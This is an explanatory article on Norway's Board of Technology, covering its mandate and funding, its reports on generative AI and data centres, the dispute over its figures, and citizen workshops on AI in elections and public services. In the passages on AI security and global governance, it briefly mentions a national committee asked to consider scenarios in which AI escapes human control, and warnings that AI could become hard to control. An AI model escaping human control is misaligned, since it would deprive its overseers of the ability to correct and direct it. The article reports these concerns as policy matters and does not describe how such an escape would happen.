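# The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and its work on artificial intelligence

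## What the Board is and how it advises parliament

The Norwegian Board of Technology is a small, independent public body that studies how new technology may affect Norwegian society and advises the country's parliament, the Storting, on how to respond. It also advises the government and tries to stimulate public debate. It publishes under its Norwegian name, *Teknologirådet*. Its subjects have included facial recognition, carbon removal and meat grown from cells, but since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 it has spent much of its time on artificial intelligence.

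Norway is a small country that buys most of its AI from companies abroad. Its members of parliament have to decide how schools, hospitals and ministries should use systems that they did not build and cannot easily inspect, and the people who know those systems best often have something to sell. The Board gives members analysis that does not come from a vendor or from the ministry whose plans they are debating. Its work also covers Norway's dependence on foreign technology. Teknologirådet's *Tech Trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) describes technology as central to how freely Norway can act among rival great powers.

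The Board does technology assessment, the study of how a technology may affect society, to inform political decisions and public debate. Someone assessing facial recognition, for example, asks how often it picks the wrong face, as an engineer testing it would, but also who would use it, whether people would know that a camera had identified them, which laws apply and what politicians could do about it.

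### Origin and tasks

The idea for the Board came from the Storting, Norway's parliament. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2012 survey by the European network of such bodies, the Storting wanted an independent body like the Danish Board of Technology, with parliament as its main audience. Members of the Storting cannot sit on the Board, on the principle that nobody should advise themselves. The founders also looked at the Netherlands, Tore Tennøe, the Board's director since 2001, recalled in *Our foreign partners*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, the Board's Dutch counterpart. Tennøe admired the Danes for involving citizens in research and debate, and the Dutch for their analysis.

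The government appointed the first Board by royal decree on 30 April 1999, according to the State Administration Database's *Teknologirådet* entry. It started small. Jasund, in *The Norwegian Board of Technology*, an early article about the new body, described 12 members and a secretariat still under construction. The statutes followed on 17 November 2000. Teknologirådet (2025), in its annual report for 2024, quotes the five tasks they lay down, which in brief are to:

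1. identify and debate the major challenges that technology raises, with people and the environment in mind;
2. keep up with technology assessment and foresight (the systematic study of possible futures) in other countries;
3. stimulate public debate about technology;
4. study what technology may offer, and what it may cost, society and the individual citizen;
5. pass the results on to the Storting, other authorities and the public.

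The same statutes also require the Board to take a position and propose measures. Tennøe, whose slogan is "don't be boring!", told the Rathenau Instituut that good advice specifies who needs to do what, who should take the lead and what the effect will be.

The Board has no power to compel anyone. It cannot pass a rule, approve a product, fine a company or stop a ministry from buying a system, and the Storting and the government can follow or ignore its advice.

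### Independence, members and money

The Board chooses its own questions and methods and sets its own rules of procedure. Its own secretariat leads the projects. The Board responds to requests from members of parliament, according to EPTA's *Norway*, but neither they nor ministers set its agenda.

The cabinet, formally the King in Council, appoints the Board's 15 members for up to four years and can reappoint each of them once. Anyone with an interest may suggest names, according to Teknologirådet's *The council and council members*. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries funds the Board through the state budget, while the Research Council of Norway, the state's research funding agency, has administrative oversight. EPTA describes that split as a safeguard, because the ministry that funds the Board does not supervise it. Still, a government that disliked the Board's advice could not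 rewrite a report, but it could choose different members when their terms ran out or propose a smaller grant.

So far the grant has grown from NOK 11.7 million in 2023 to 13.0 million in 2024 and 13.3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from mnemonic, a Norwegian cybersecurity company whose head of research and development, Siri Bromander, joined the Board in January 2025. The current members serve until the end of 2028. Eight are new and seven returned from the previous term, including the chair, Sverre Gotaas, who runs an industrial park company. Their fields include AI, geopolitics, health, fisheries, climate and biotechnology. The members normally meet five times a year to set the strategy and choose projects. A secretariat in Oslo, which had eight permanent staff in 2024, does the daily work.

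The Board's office is small for so wide a mandate, and its budget is tight. In 2024 it had an income of NOK 13.1 million, nearly all of it from the ministry, and costs of 14.9 million, including 10.2 million for salaries and other staff costs. It covered the gap from its reserves, which fell from 2.1 million to 0.3 million over the year. The Board attributed the shortfall mainly to two temporary expenses, its year as president of the European network and maintenance of its offices. But the 2025 grant was still smaller than the 2024 costs. Income from outside projects had fallen to about NOK 61,000, and the Board expected to need at least one new externally funded project.

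According to Teknologirådet's *Summary of the evaluation of the Norwegian Board of Technology*, the evaluators of the Board's first decade rated it highly for competence, credibility and getting a lot out of few resources. They also found that a lack of money was already making it hard for the Board to choose between its many tasks. The evaluators relied heavily on interviews with people who had dealt with the Board, along with documents, a self-assessment and a study of its media coverage, so the evaluation is better evidence of the Board's reputation than of its effect on policy.

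### How a project runs

The Board organises all its work around projects, which it chooses through a long process. As EPTA described the procedure in 2012, the secretariat gathered proposals from researchers, companies, officials, politicians and private individuals, and drew up a list of 50 to 100 ideas. The members chose about 20 for a closer look. The secretariat then assessed each idea's importance to society, technological content, political interest and what the Board could add, and the members decided on the final portfolio at a workshop near the end of the year. They left some capacity free for unforeseen developments.

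The 2024 annual report lists much the same criteria but adds that a project must fit the current strategy. The Board had picked new slimming drugs as one of its five trends for 2024, but decided not to follow the subject up because it fell outside the strategy.

In 2024 the Board published a short report on AI's use of energy and other scarce resources. In autumn 2025 it began a larger study of data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI runs. *Datasentre i Norge*, the project description, reports that Norway had 84 data centres in September 2025 and that they used about two per cent of the country's electricity. Thema, a consultancy, estimated that the share could reach six per cent by 2030. Data centres also accounted for 40 per cent of the grid capacity that the network operator had reserved for future customers. The Board wanted to know what wider benefits the centres bring,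 what role they should play in the energy system, and how politicians should weigh them against other uses of limited power, land and labour.

The Board then appointed an expert group, a panel of outside specialists who help to shape a project, assess the evidence and propose measures. The group had six members: professors of energy law, electrical engineering and economics, a research manager in thermal energy, a department head from the national supercomputing provider Sigma2, and Gotaas, the Board's chair. It first met on 26 September 2025. According to EPTA, such a group usually meets six to eight times over four to twelve months, and a project manager from the secretariat leads the process and does most of the writing.

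The Board's fifteen members receive briefings during a project but normally leave the conclusions to the expert group. A recommendation "from the Board" is therefore usually one that a few specialists and a project manager have agreed on, without a vote by the full membership. The evaluation of the Board's first decade already raised the questions of how far the Board needed to speak with a single voice and how it could best raise controversial issues publicly.

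The Board's statutes require it to give weight to methods that bring the judgement of lay people directly into its assessments. In a consensus conference, citizens who are neither experts nor lobbyists weigh a technical question against their own experience and values. In a scenario workshop, participants respond to descriptions of alternative futures. At a hearing, outside experts and affected groups comment on an expert group's key questions or draft recommendations. The evaluators found that the Board involved citizens less as its first decade went on, and the published plan for the data-centre project mentions an expert group but no citizen panel. For questions that depend more on values, the Board has consulted the public directly. Teknologirådet's *Citizen Workshop* describes one such event, to which the Board invited 26 randomly selected people to discuss AI in public services.

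Most projects end with a free report and a proposal to the Storting. EPTA's survey describes a four-page summary with clear recommendations, a presentation to the standing committee that handles the subject, and often an open meeting at the parliament. Press coverage also matters, and the data-centre project drew criticism there. The Board had planned to publish by the summer of 2026. At the end of September, Resvoll (2026) reported in *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* that the industry association Norsk Datasenterindustri objected to the Board sharing a summary without making all the underlying figures available. Days later, Resvoll (2026) reported in *Teknologirådet* that the Board saw little sign of many new jobs in programming and AI.

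People disagreed about what the Board had recommended. In *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp*, the commentator Arild Haraldsen (2026) argued that its findings did not justify a halt to building data centres. He read the report as a call for clear national priorities, so that the centres would become an industrial opportunity of real use to society. Frisch (2026), in *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, wanted the Board closed and suggested that in 1905 it would probably have tried to stop the founding of Norsk Hydro, one of Norway's great industrial companies. The Board's director, Tennøe (2026), replied within the week in *Norge trenger teknologiråd*, arguing that an industry growing at record speed must put up with a debate about priorities and public benefit.

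The Board has most reason to worry about the complaint about its figures. It cannot compel anybody, so it depends on others trusting its figures, which they can check only if they can see them.

### Channels to politicians

Besides publishing reports, the Board supports the technology group (*Teknogruppa*), a forum that some Storting members with an interest in technology set up in 2014 because debate about new technology often came too late. The group is open to all parties, and the steering board it elected in 2021 had six members, each from a different party. The Board acts as the group's permanent secretariat, suggesting topics and helping to run the meetings. Some meetings are closed and held at the Storting, while others are online and open to anyone. The group held four meetings in 2024. One was about the Board's yearly list of technology trends, from which the group also picks subjects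 for later meetings. The other three dealt with AI and copyright, digital influence on elections, and the European Union's AI Act, which Norway is to apply through the European Economic Area agreement.

The group's meetings may be where the Board has most influence on what politicians discuss, since it can raise a subject before there is a bill to vote on. Between meetings, its staff take part in committee hearings and supply material to committees, party groups and individual members. They also speak to parties that are still writing their programmes. On one day in January 2024, they addressed the Conservatives' programme committee about Norwegian AI models and the Liberals' about AI in health care.

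The Board also advises the government. In 2024 it gave presentations to many ministries and agencies, from the foreign ministry to the tax administration, and provided input to official inquiries that asked for it. In September that year it joined the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, and about 20 others at a round table on AI in the public sector. In total, the Board gave 86 talks in 2024. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources and that the longer-term effect of its advice is hard to measure, because political decisions always have many sources.

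The Board belongs to European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), the network behind the 2012 survey. EPTA had 26 members in 2024, each with ties to its own parliament, and it has taken in associates from as far away as Chile, Japan and South Korea. The members compare methods, hold yearly meetings of directors and a conference for parliamentarians, and write a joint report on a common subject. Membership lets an office of eight learn from work done elsewhere with few resources, and the evaluators of the Board's first decade thought it particularly important for the Board's skills and its ability to spot new issues. Leading the network takes more resources. The Board held the presidency in 2006, 2014 and 2024, and in 2024 it chose AI and democracy as the theme, led the joint report and hosted the conference at the Storting.

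### The strategy for 2024–2027

The Board adopted its current strategy in November 2023. It expected accelerating climate change and the rise of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) to change Norway most during the strategy period, and it set a priority for each. The first is technology policy within the limits of what nature can bear. The second is "democratic artificial intelligence", for which the Board gave itself four roles.

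The Board wants to monitor regulation and new policy by following what lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and elsewhere are doing and working out what room that leaves Norway. It also wants to promote AI that is useful to society, and its 2024 report on generative AI supports this aim with proposals for Norwegian computing power and language models. Its third aim is to offer an arena where people can address the risks of AI. Teknologirådet's *Artificial intelligence* overview announces a project that fits this aim, on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at a human level. Promoting a technology and discussing its dangers can conflict, but the statutes require the Board to look at both opportunities and challenges.

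The last role is to run a "democracy lab" for AI. Throughout the strategy period, the Board is to involve lay people and people affected by AI in its work, and to try out new ways of doing so. It also decided to critically test AI as a tool in its own office.

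## Reports on AI and what became of their recommendations

In 2018, the Board published *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities, Challenges and a Plan for Norway*. Machines had recently learned to interpret text, speech and images, and the Board expected them to do advanced work faster and more cheaply than people. It thought AI could improve welfare services but could also threaten citizens' rights and increase inequality. The report mainly called for a national AI strategy. It also made 14 proposals, on subjects including the expertise the country needed, the use of personal data and how Norwegians wanted their society to develop.

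The Norwegian government published a national AI strategy in January 2020. It covered skills, data and ethical principles, all of which were also in the Board's report. But Finland, Sweden and Denmark already had AI strategies by then, and almost any strategy of the period dealt with skills and data. The overlap is too general to show that the strategy would have been different without the Board's report.

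The 2020 strategy is similar to what the Board had asked for, but similarity alone does not show that the Board's recommendations caused it. The government and the Board may have agreed for unrelated reasons. If an official document cites a Board report, somebody involved in writing it knew of the report, though they may have wanted only a definition or a figure. Stronger evidence would be a minister giving the report as the reason for a policy, or a draft that changed after the Board gave its advice. It also helps to check whether others had proposed the same policy earlier and whether the law required it anyway.

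### The 2024 report on generative AI

The Norwegian Board of Technology returned to AI after the release of ChatGPT. In its project description, it called the release an "iPhone moment" because a powerful technology had become easy to use and good for almost anything. It invited seven people with broad expertise to form an expert group, which first met in March 2023. The group's questions included whether Norway needed its own large language models, trained on Norwegian data, and how the technology would affect schools, jobs, copyright and public administration.

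*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway* came out on 30 May 2024. The Board launched it at an open online meeting with a state secretary (a junior minister) from the digitalisation ministry, three members of the Storting and two members of the expert group.

The group reasoned that earlier information technology had mainly affected manual and rule-based work, while generative AI would affect knowledge workers and creative professions, replacing some jobs and complementing others. Because the models are expensive to develop and hard to inspect, the largest technology companies had gained most of the control over how the models work. Convincing fake images, sound and video also made fraud and disinformation easier. The group regarded the AI Act as a good foundation for Norwegian regulation and an opportunity for national policy, if Norway acted quickly.

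It made twelve recommendations, which Teknologirådet sets out in its English summary. In brief, Norway should:

1. let the existing regulators enforce the AI Act in their own sectors, with one strong coordinator to help them;
2. create a regulatory sandbox, where organisations test AI systems with guidance from the authorities, under the Directorate for Digitalisation, and widen it into an AI incubator for public administration;
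3. set up a network to solve public bodies' common problems with generative AI, under Skate, a forum of public-sector leaders;
4. give the National Library the task of making high-quality Norwegian data available and paying the rights holders, without opening the data to everyone;
5. build more powerful supercomputers and treat computing power as national infrastructure;
6. develop and run Norwegian language models as a shared national service;
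7. have a research institution set quality standards for Norwegian language models;
8. draw up guidelines for labelling AI-generated content;
9. agree on cross-party rules for generative AI in election campaigns before the 2025 parliamentary election;
10. expand fact-checking, through the non-profit Faktisk.no or a new national centre;
11. establish a national function to identify foreign disinformation campaigns and advise on them;
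12. strengthen the national capacity to analyse AI threats and develop risk scenarios, form Norwegian positions on global AI governance, and secure a seat in the EU's new governance bodies.

Several of these proposals name the body that should act, which makes them easier to follow up than a call for a strategy. The original list of questions included schools and jobs, but none of the twelve recommendations is directly about either.

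### What happened to the proposals

The Board's evidence of its influence consists mainly of citations. In its annual report for 2024, Teknologirådet lists references to the report in the government's digitalisation strategy, a Research Council report on high-performance computing, the Directorate of Health's overview of AI terms and the government's online list of AI resources. The strategy came out in September 2024, less than four months after the report, so much of it had presumably been drafted before the report appeared. The Board does not say what the strategy cites the report for, or whether it took up any of the recommendations, so the strategy is classed here as "cited".

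Later policy resembles several of the recommendations, but in none of these cases is there evidence that the report caused it.

The government's actions most closely resemble the expert group's recommendations 1 and 2, on oversight and the sandbox. In 2025 the government chose the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, to coordinate the supervision of AI. It also announced KI-Norge, a unit in the Directorate for Digitalisation with an AI sandbox, and in June it sent a draft AI law out for consultation. But the AI Act requires countries to name supervisory authorities and provide a sandbox, so Norway would have needed both even if the Board had published nothing. The group's own contribution was to recommend putting the sandbox in the Directorate for Digitalisation. The government did so, but the directorate already advised public bodies on AI and was an obvious candidate.

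The state budget for 2025 gave the National Library money to train Norwegian language models and make them available. This is similar to recommendation 6 and, because it gives the library a central role, partly similar to recommendation 4. However, the library had been training models on its own collections since before the expert group first met, and the government may have funded it for that experience rather than because of the recommendations.

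Sigma2 opened a new national supercomputer, Olivia, in 2025, in line with Recommendation 5 on computing power. The Board cannot have prompted the purchase, because its report had come out only about a year earlier and a supercomputer takes longer than that to plan and buy. The Research Council's citation of the Board is firmer evidence of influence, since it shows that the Board's analysis reached people who advise the state on future supercomputers. Researchers and companies were also asking for more computing power.

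There is even less evidence that anyone adopted the problem-solving network (recommendation 3) or the quality standards (recommendation 7). In its account of the project in the annual report, the Board lists talks, interviews and citations but names no body that had taken up either idea.

Recommendation 12, on AI security, somewhat resembles work that the government began in autumn 2026. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler*, reported that an expert committee on AI and national security first met on 13 November. The committee, chaired by Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University, is to deliver its advice by 1 March 2027. The government will use the advice in a new national AI strategy and a revised national security strategy. It wants the committee to take even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to AI that escapes human control.

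That is the kind of threat analysis the Board's group had asked for, but the group wanted a formal, lasting capacity and the committee has less than four months. The government has also been forming a position on global governance, another part of recommendation 12. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued an international appeal on AI. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the appeal followed warnings from company leaders, developers and researchers that the technology could become hard to control. The appeal is similar to what the group recommended in May 2024, but those warnings are a more likely cause.

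### The data-centre report

The Board published *Datasentre i Norge – vurderinger av samfunnsnytte* ("Data Centres in Norway – Assessments of Societal Benefit") in early October 2026, about a week after the broadcaster NRK reported on a summary of it. Haraldsen complained that politicians had called for an immediate halt to construction before the full report was available.

The connected capacity of Norwegian data centres grew from 135 megawatts in 2019 to 964 in 2026, according to the NRK story *Ny rapport* (Bredin and Løndal, 2026). Companies had reserved another 4,220 megawatts for the years up to 2035. *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reported that data-centre projects without a reservation were queuing for about 8,800 megawatts more, or 56 per cent of the waiting list for the grid. Øivind A. Nilsen, an NHH professor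 and member of the Board's expert group, cautioned that many projects in the queue would never be built.

The expert group objected to how Norway allocates grid capacity. Statnett, the state-owned grid operator, gives priority to projects that are ready to go ahead. Defending the report, Tennøe explained that data-centre owners tend to get capacity first because they have capital and can build quickly. The rules do not distinguish between a centre that stores data vital to society and one that serves commercial entertainment. According to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to value creation and jobs*, a chapter of its 2025 data-centre strategy, data centres should create jobs and local value. The Board argued that Norway lacks the tools to steer the industry towards the government's goals.

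It also doubted that much of the value stays in Norway. The report distinguishes between the owner of a data centre, the companies that keep it running, and those whose services use its computing power. According to Haraldsen, most of the value comes from the services, and Tennøe wrote that the income from these goes mainly to the technology giants. Foreign companies own about 90 per cent of the capacity. Most of the jobs are temporary ones during construction. Statistics Norway, the national statistics agency, counted 677 people directly employed in the industry in 2024. There is also a security argument that a centre on Norwegian soil is not necessarily under Norwegian control if its owner is subject to American law.

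The Board's answer was to judge projects by their benefit to society. The expert group considered four kinds:

- value creation, both local and national;
- contributions to the energy system, such as surplus heat and reserve power;
- the use of land and water;
- strategic capacity and digital sovereignty, meaning Norway's control over the systems it depends on.

These criteria set out what politicians should compare, but not how to weigh it. Nilsen gave the example of two projects that each need 100 megawatts, one with few jobs and little strategic value, the other with important AI capacity or large benefits for the rest of the economy. That choice is easy, but a ministry would find it much harder to choose between a centre that heats a town and one that stores health records. At the end of October, Tennøe wrote that later in the year the group would propose a mechanism for setting priorities.

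The Storting had taken up the idea before the report appeared. *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om Representantforslag*, a Storting committee report from the 2025–26 session, covers a proposal by six members for a national licensing system with criteria for societal benefit, openness about owners and customers, and use of the waste heat. In March 2026, a majority in the Storting asked the government to assess the societal benefit of new data centres. The October report cannot have prompted that request, but the Board may have influenced the discussion while its project was under way.

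### The dispute over the figures

The Board's figures on ownership and jobs have held up well. On 29 October, the consultancy Menon Economics published an analysis for the government. According to Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026), it found that 94 per cent of the value created by Norwegian data centres in 2025 was tied to foreign owners, and that the operators employed only about 600 people. An earlier report from the research institute SINTEF and the technical university NTNU also found that data centres create less value locally than power-intensive industry, according to Resvoll (2026), in *Rapport*. Two members of the Board's expert group work at SINTEF and NTNU, so Menon's analysis is the more independent check.

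The forecasts of power use are more open to challenge. Øystein Eriksen Søreide, who heads the technology employers' association Abelia, called the document a scare report in an interview for *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet* (Wilhelmsen and Andreassen, 2026). He objected to the statement that data centres could in theory use more than half of Norway's hydropower in 2036. The energy directorate, NVE, expected them to use 8 terawatt-hours in 2030, while power-intensive industry already uses more than 35. Tennøe answered that in 2024 NVE had not expected data centres' consumption to reach 4 terawatt-hours before 2030, but it had already reached 3.3 in 2025.

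Menon's scenarios for 2035 range from 17 to 37 terawatt-hours. The highest is far below the Board's theoretical maximum, but it is roughly a quarter of Norway's present electricity consumption and as much as all power-intensive industry uses now.

On 26 October, Digi.no published a call by Stein Jacob Frisch to close the Board. Frisch is a partner in a public relations agency and has worked closely with data-centre companies for eight years. He criticised the Board's comparison of data centres with traditional industry, mainly because it relied on old statistics. Statistics Norway had just published figures for 2024, in which value creation from data centres was 41 per cent higher than in 2023 and just below the corresponding figure for power-intensive industry. Frisch argued that the Board should have waited two weeks, because the new figure removed the whole basis for its main conclusion.

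Tennøe accepted that the gap had shrunk, but pointed out that other industry still created more value per unit of electricity and that this was only one part of the assessment. Both men were describing the same figures, but Frisch was wrong that these overturned the Board's argument, which also rests on ownership, permanent jobs and the lack of any system for setting priorities. However, the summary's description of value creation as considerably lower than in traditional industry was out of date within a month.

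Frisch also complained that the comparison ignored traditional industry's subsidised power and low electricity tax. Cheap power lowers a factory's costs and so raises the value it appears to create. Tennøe's reply did not address this objection.

The two sides also disagree about suppliers. The Board expected much of the supplier industry to disappear once construction ended. Frisch expected it to grow, because data centres replace their servers every three to five years and regularly rebuild their cooling and power systems. He noted that suppliers account for about 88 per cent of the jobs in Norwegian oil and gas. Data centres will need maintenance and new equipment, but most servers and processors come from abroad, and the comparison with oil is weak evidence of how much of the work Norwegian firms would get.

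On foreign ownership, Frisch recalled that foreign investors had supplied 92 per cent of the capital when Norsk Hydro was founded at Rjukan in 1905. Tennøe replied that the Storting at the time had set conditions for foreign capital. It passed licensing laws and a right of reversion, which eventually brought privately developed waterfalls into public ownership. He also said that Denmark had temporarily stopped all new grid connections, Finland had removed tax advantages for data centres, and Ireland required new ones to bring their own power production. More developers would probably come, he said, if Norway alone made no demands.

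Frisch's ties to the industry are a reason to check his claims carefully, and the Board's ties are a reason to check its claims too. Gotaas, who chairs the Board and is a member of the expert group, runs the industrial park at Herøya. Traditional industry fears losing the competition for electricity, and Herøya's industrial association was among those who demanded stricter regulation of data centres when NRK published the summary.

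Frisch argued for closing the Board altogether, citing its record on industrial policy. In 2021 it had said that Norway was well placed to develop a substantial hydrogen industry, and in 2022 that batteries were among the country's most promising green opportunities. Tennøe did not respond to this point either. This record is a reason to be sceptical of the Board's predictions about which industries will succeed. It has less bearing on the data-centre report, whose main findings concern who owns the centres, how many people work in them and how Norway allocates grid capacity.

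## Elections, democracy and the citizen workshops

Generative AI lets almost anyone fake a recording of a party leader, which used to take skill, time and equipment. The same tools can write one message in many versions, each aimed at a different group of voters. In 2019, before ChatGPT, the Norwegian Board of Technology had already warned that people could use social media to manipulate voters secretly and spread fake news, and generative AI now lets them produce more material to post.

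Norway had seen little of this before 2024. In April 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch drew criticism for posting realistic AI images of Colombian police arresting activists, although Colombian activists had encouraged the use of AI to protect real people's identities. During the local elections later that year, someone made a parody website for Sørlandspartiet, a local list, with pictures of candidates who did not exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025) describes the parody website. The report is by the Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections, eight specialists whom the government appointed in June 2024.

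### What AI did in the elections of 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024, and the Board followed how campaigns used AI. AI's effect is hard to measure, but the Board's policy brief *Artificial intelligence in the super election year of 2024* reports a common conclusion that it did not decide the outcomes. The Board found no indication that AI had significantly influenced the elections in the European Union, India or Taiwan.

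The Board noted in its project description, *Artificial intelligence and elections*, that propaganda, parody and satire made with AI flourished during India's election campaign. But the "deepfake doomsday" that many had feared did not arrive. (A deepfake is a realistic AI forgery of a person's face or voice.) Much of the Indian material was ordinary campaigning with new tools, which is legal in democracies.

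The United States is the Board's main example of a country where AI-generated disinformation probably affected an election. The Board cites the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, which concluded that the disinformation had probably polarised the American election. Opinion polls suggested that false claims had affected how people saw the candidates and the issues. The disinformation seems to have strengthened people's existing views without moving them from one candidate to another. Even this is uncertain, because people who already dislike a candidate are more willing to believe a false story about them.

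Denmark had a smaller case with a clearer result. In April 2024 the Danish People's Party posted a fake video in which the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that the government would abolish Christmas and Easter and make Eid al-Fitr the country's only public holiday. Nobody has shown that the video changed any votes, but it led the other parties to negotiate an agreement on deepfakes.

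The government's expert group was most disturbed by Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the presidential election in December 2024. Foreign and domestic actors there had combined AI, social media and a very large cyber operation. Because they used so many methods at once, it is hard to tell from this case what generative AI did by itself. The group generally thought that AI had so far mainly reinforced existing threats.

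*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute in New York, compares predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024 and criticises the predictions. The Board's European partners thought it too early to call the fears exaggerated, because AI content also circulates in closed chats and groups, where it is hard to detect. The partners and the Norwegian expert group added that exaggerated warnings also do harm, because people who expect fakes everywhere may stop trusting true information.

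### A citizen panel on campaign rules

On 5 September 2024, the Board held a citizen workshop on rules for AI in the 2025 election campaign, the first of two workshops that autumn under its "democracy lab". It put the question to voters because parties that write campaign rules are regulating themselves, and specialists who can often tell whether a video is fake have no special authority on whether a satirical fake of the prime minister is fair.

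A panel of 29 citizens took part in the two events, according to Teknologirådet. At the first, the Board asked about their attitudes to AI in politics. The citizens then made specific proposals for how politicians should use the technology and when they should not. The Board published the proposals with its own analysis and an account of the method, and presented the findings to politicians.

### The workshop on public services

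On 28 November, the panel discussed its second subject, AI in public services. According to the Board's June 2025 report on the discussion, 26 randomly selected people took part.

The Board wrote three stories about imagined future services, because few people have a ready opinion about a service that does not exist. One was about a digital companion for pregnant women, another about a personalised AI psychologist, and the third about authorities using predictions about young people to decide when to step in. The participants discussed the stories in five groups, each led by a moderator from the Board, and filled in a survey that covered several of the same points.

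Teknologirådet found that the participants were fundamentally positive about AI, but with conditions. They wanted strong data security and privacy, equal access, and municipalities that work together on shared solutions. They thought the authorities should use AI to simplify services and use the resources this frees up to improve them. They also thought AI could supplement professionals but not always replace them. They wanted the authorities to start where the consequences are small and to be cautious with predictive analytics, the kind of system in the story about young people.

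The advice to start small is probably the most useful to a ministry, because it concerns what to do first. The government had set targets for 80 per cent of public bodies to use AI by 2025 and all of them by 2030, but fewer than half had any experience with it in 2024. An agency can meet such a target either by using AI to summarise internal documents or by putting a chatbot in charge of psychological counselling, and the panel's advice favours starting with the former.

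### What 26 people can and cannot show

A group of this size is good for finding out why people hold their views. Someone who opposes an AI psychologist can explain in discussion whether the problem is privacy, the quality of the advice or the loss of human contact, and may turn out to accept the service as a supplement. Designers of such a service can use these details, which a tick-box survey would miss.

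The workshop cannot show what share of Norwegians hold a given view. Even if the 26 participants were a perfect random sample, the margin of error on a result near 50 per cent would be about 19 percentage points either way. The sample is unlikely to be perfect, because people who accept an invitation to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than those who decline. The Board also chose the stories and led the groups, and other stories might have produced different advice.

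A larger survey from the same year by SIFO (2025), a Norwegian consumer research institute, found that most people fear the AI race will get out of control and that AI will eventually become an existential threat. The workshop participants were mostly positive, but both results can be right. The Board had asked them about particular services, and SIFO's respondents also saw potential in particular AI products while fearing rapid, uncontrolled development.

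Organisers can combine a citizens' assembly with a survey. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, in French-speaking Switzerland, held an assembly on AI with 40 members and also drew on a survey of 734 people. Its final report, *Bürger:innenversammlung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), contains 20 proposals from the citizens. A survey of that size can show whether a worry raised in the assembly is common outside it. The Board surveyed only its own participants. A large survey would be expensive for such a small office, but without one, the Board's findings are best read as conditions that some citizens set and others may share.

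### The European report and the conference in Oslo

While the panel met in Oslo, the Board led a comparison of what other countries were doing, as that year's president of EPTA. Nineteen members, including bodies in Japan and the United States, wrote chapters for EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). The Board wrote the Norwegian chapter and the summary for policymakers. Each member covered campaigns and public debate, parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI, including national sovereignty.

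The members did not expect any single measure to stop election disinformation. They recommended "digital resilience", a combination of policies that help people and institutions resist disinformation while protecting freedom of expression. Examples range from labelling requirements to new agencies. The Netherlands starts from the principle that the government should neither label nor refute disinformation on citizens' behalf. A French law from May 2024 requires parties to disclose any use of AI in their communications.

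A total ban on AI in campaigns would also prevent some beneficial uses. One Swiss member of parliament with a speech impairment used a synthetic voice to present policies on video. Another Swiss candidate set up a chatbot to answer voters' questions.

The members wanted governments to say clearly what AI may be used for in public services, to build up their own expertise, and to be careful about automating decisions that affect people's lives. In France, a language model adapted for the parliament and government summarises amendments to bills and sends them to the right committee. This used to take six to ten hours and now takes 15 minutes. In Austria, the employment service launched a chatbot for career advice, and critics found that it gave young men and women different suggestions. A teenager using the chatbot is less likely to notice this difference than an official is to notice a misdirected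 amendment.

The chapter on control starts from the fact that a handful of foreign companies, most of them American, have the skills, data and computing power to build the leading models. The members thought competitive industry and good public services required stable access to data, computing power and tailored AI models. They also argued that AI in energy, water and communications should largely run on domestically controlled models. Norway has an advantage in data because its National Library has been digitising its whole collection since 2006. A government-commissioned research project found that Norwegian models improved when trained on copyrighted material such as books. Training on fiction alone, however, made their grammar and punctuation worse, a result known as the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate.

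The report is more useful as a catalogue of policies than as a guide to which ones work, because each body described its own country, many of the measures were only months old, and few had any results yet.

The Board presented the report at the Storting on 21 October 2024. Representatives of 27 parliaments came, and 41 of the 100 participants were parliamentarians. The Storting's president, Masud Gharahkhani, welcomed them, and four members of the steering board of the Storting's technology group took part in the programme.

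### Did the parties agree on rules?

In Recommendation 9 of its 2024 report, the Board called for the parties to agree on rules for generative AI in campaigns before the September 2025 election. The parties in the Storting partly followed this recommendation in November 2024, when they agreed not to make, use or spread deepfakes.

The Board claims some of the credit. It had made the recommendation in May and argued for it in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*, and it writes that the Liberal Party took the initiative to develop such rules against this background. This is a stronger claim than the citations the Board offers for most of its other recommendations, because it names a party and an action it took. It is also plausible, since Grunde Almeland, a Liberal member of the Storting, was deputy leader of the technology group and spoke at several of the Board's meetings that year.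 But the claim comes from the Board itself, and the Liberals had other models to follow.

European parties had made a similar promise before the European Parliament election in June 2024. They pledged to refrain from "producing, using or disseminating" deepfakes that falsely depict candidates without their consent, and to label AI-generated content. The Norwegian parties' promise uses the same three verbs. Seven Danish parties also made an agreement that June. The Board may well have helped put the subject on the agenda in Norway, but the content of the promise probably came from abroad.

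The agreement is also narrower than the recommendation, which covered generative AI in general. It covers deepfakes but does not address whether a party may use AI to write thousands of personalised messages or to illustrate a poster with people who do not exist. The government's expert group welcomed the agreement but suggested that the parties consider common guidelines for AI more broadly. The Board has not named any proposal from the citizen panel that the parties adopted.

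Another weakness of such voluntary agreements is that they bind only the parties that sign them and do nothing about anonymous accounts or foreign governments. In Denmark, the Danish People's Party, whose video had started the negotiations, refused to sign, as did the Liberal Alliance. According to the Library of Congress (2024), they objected that the agreement would restrict ordinary political satire and humour. In Switzerland, two large parties stayed out of a similar agreement.

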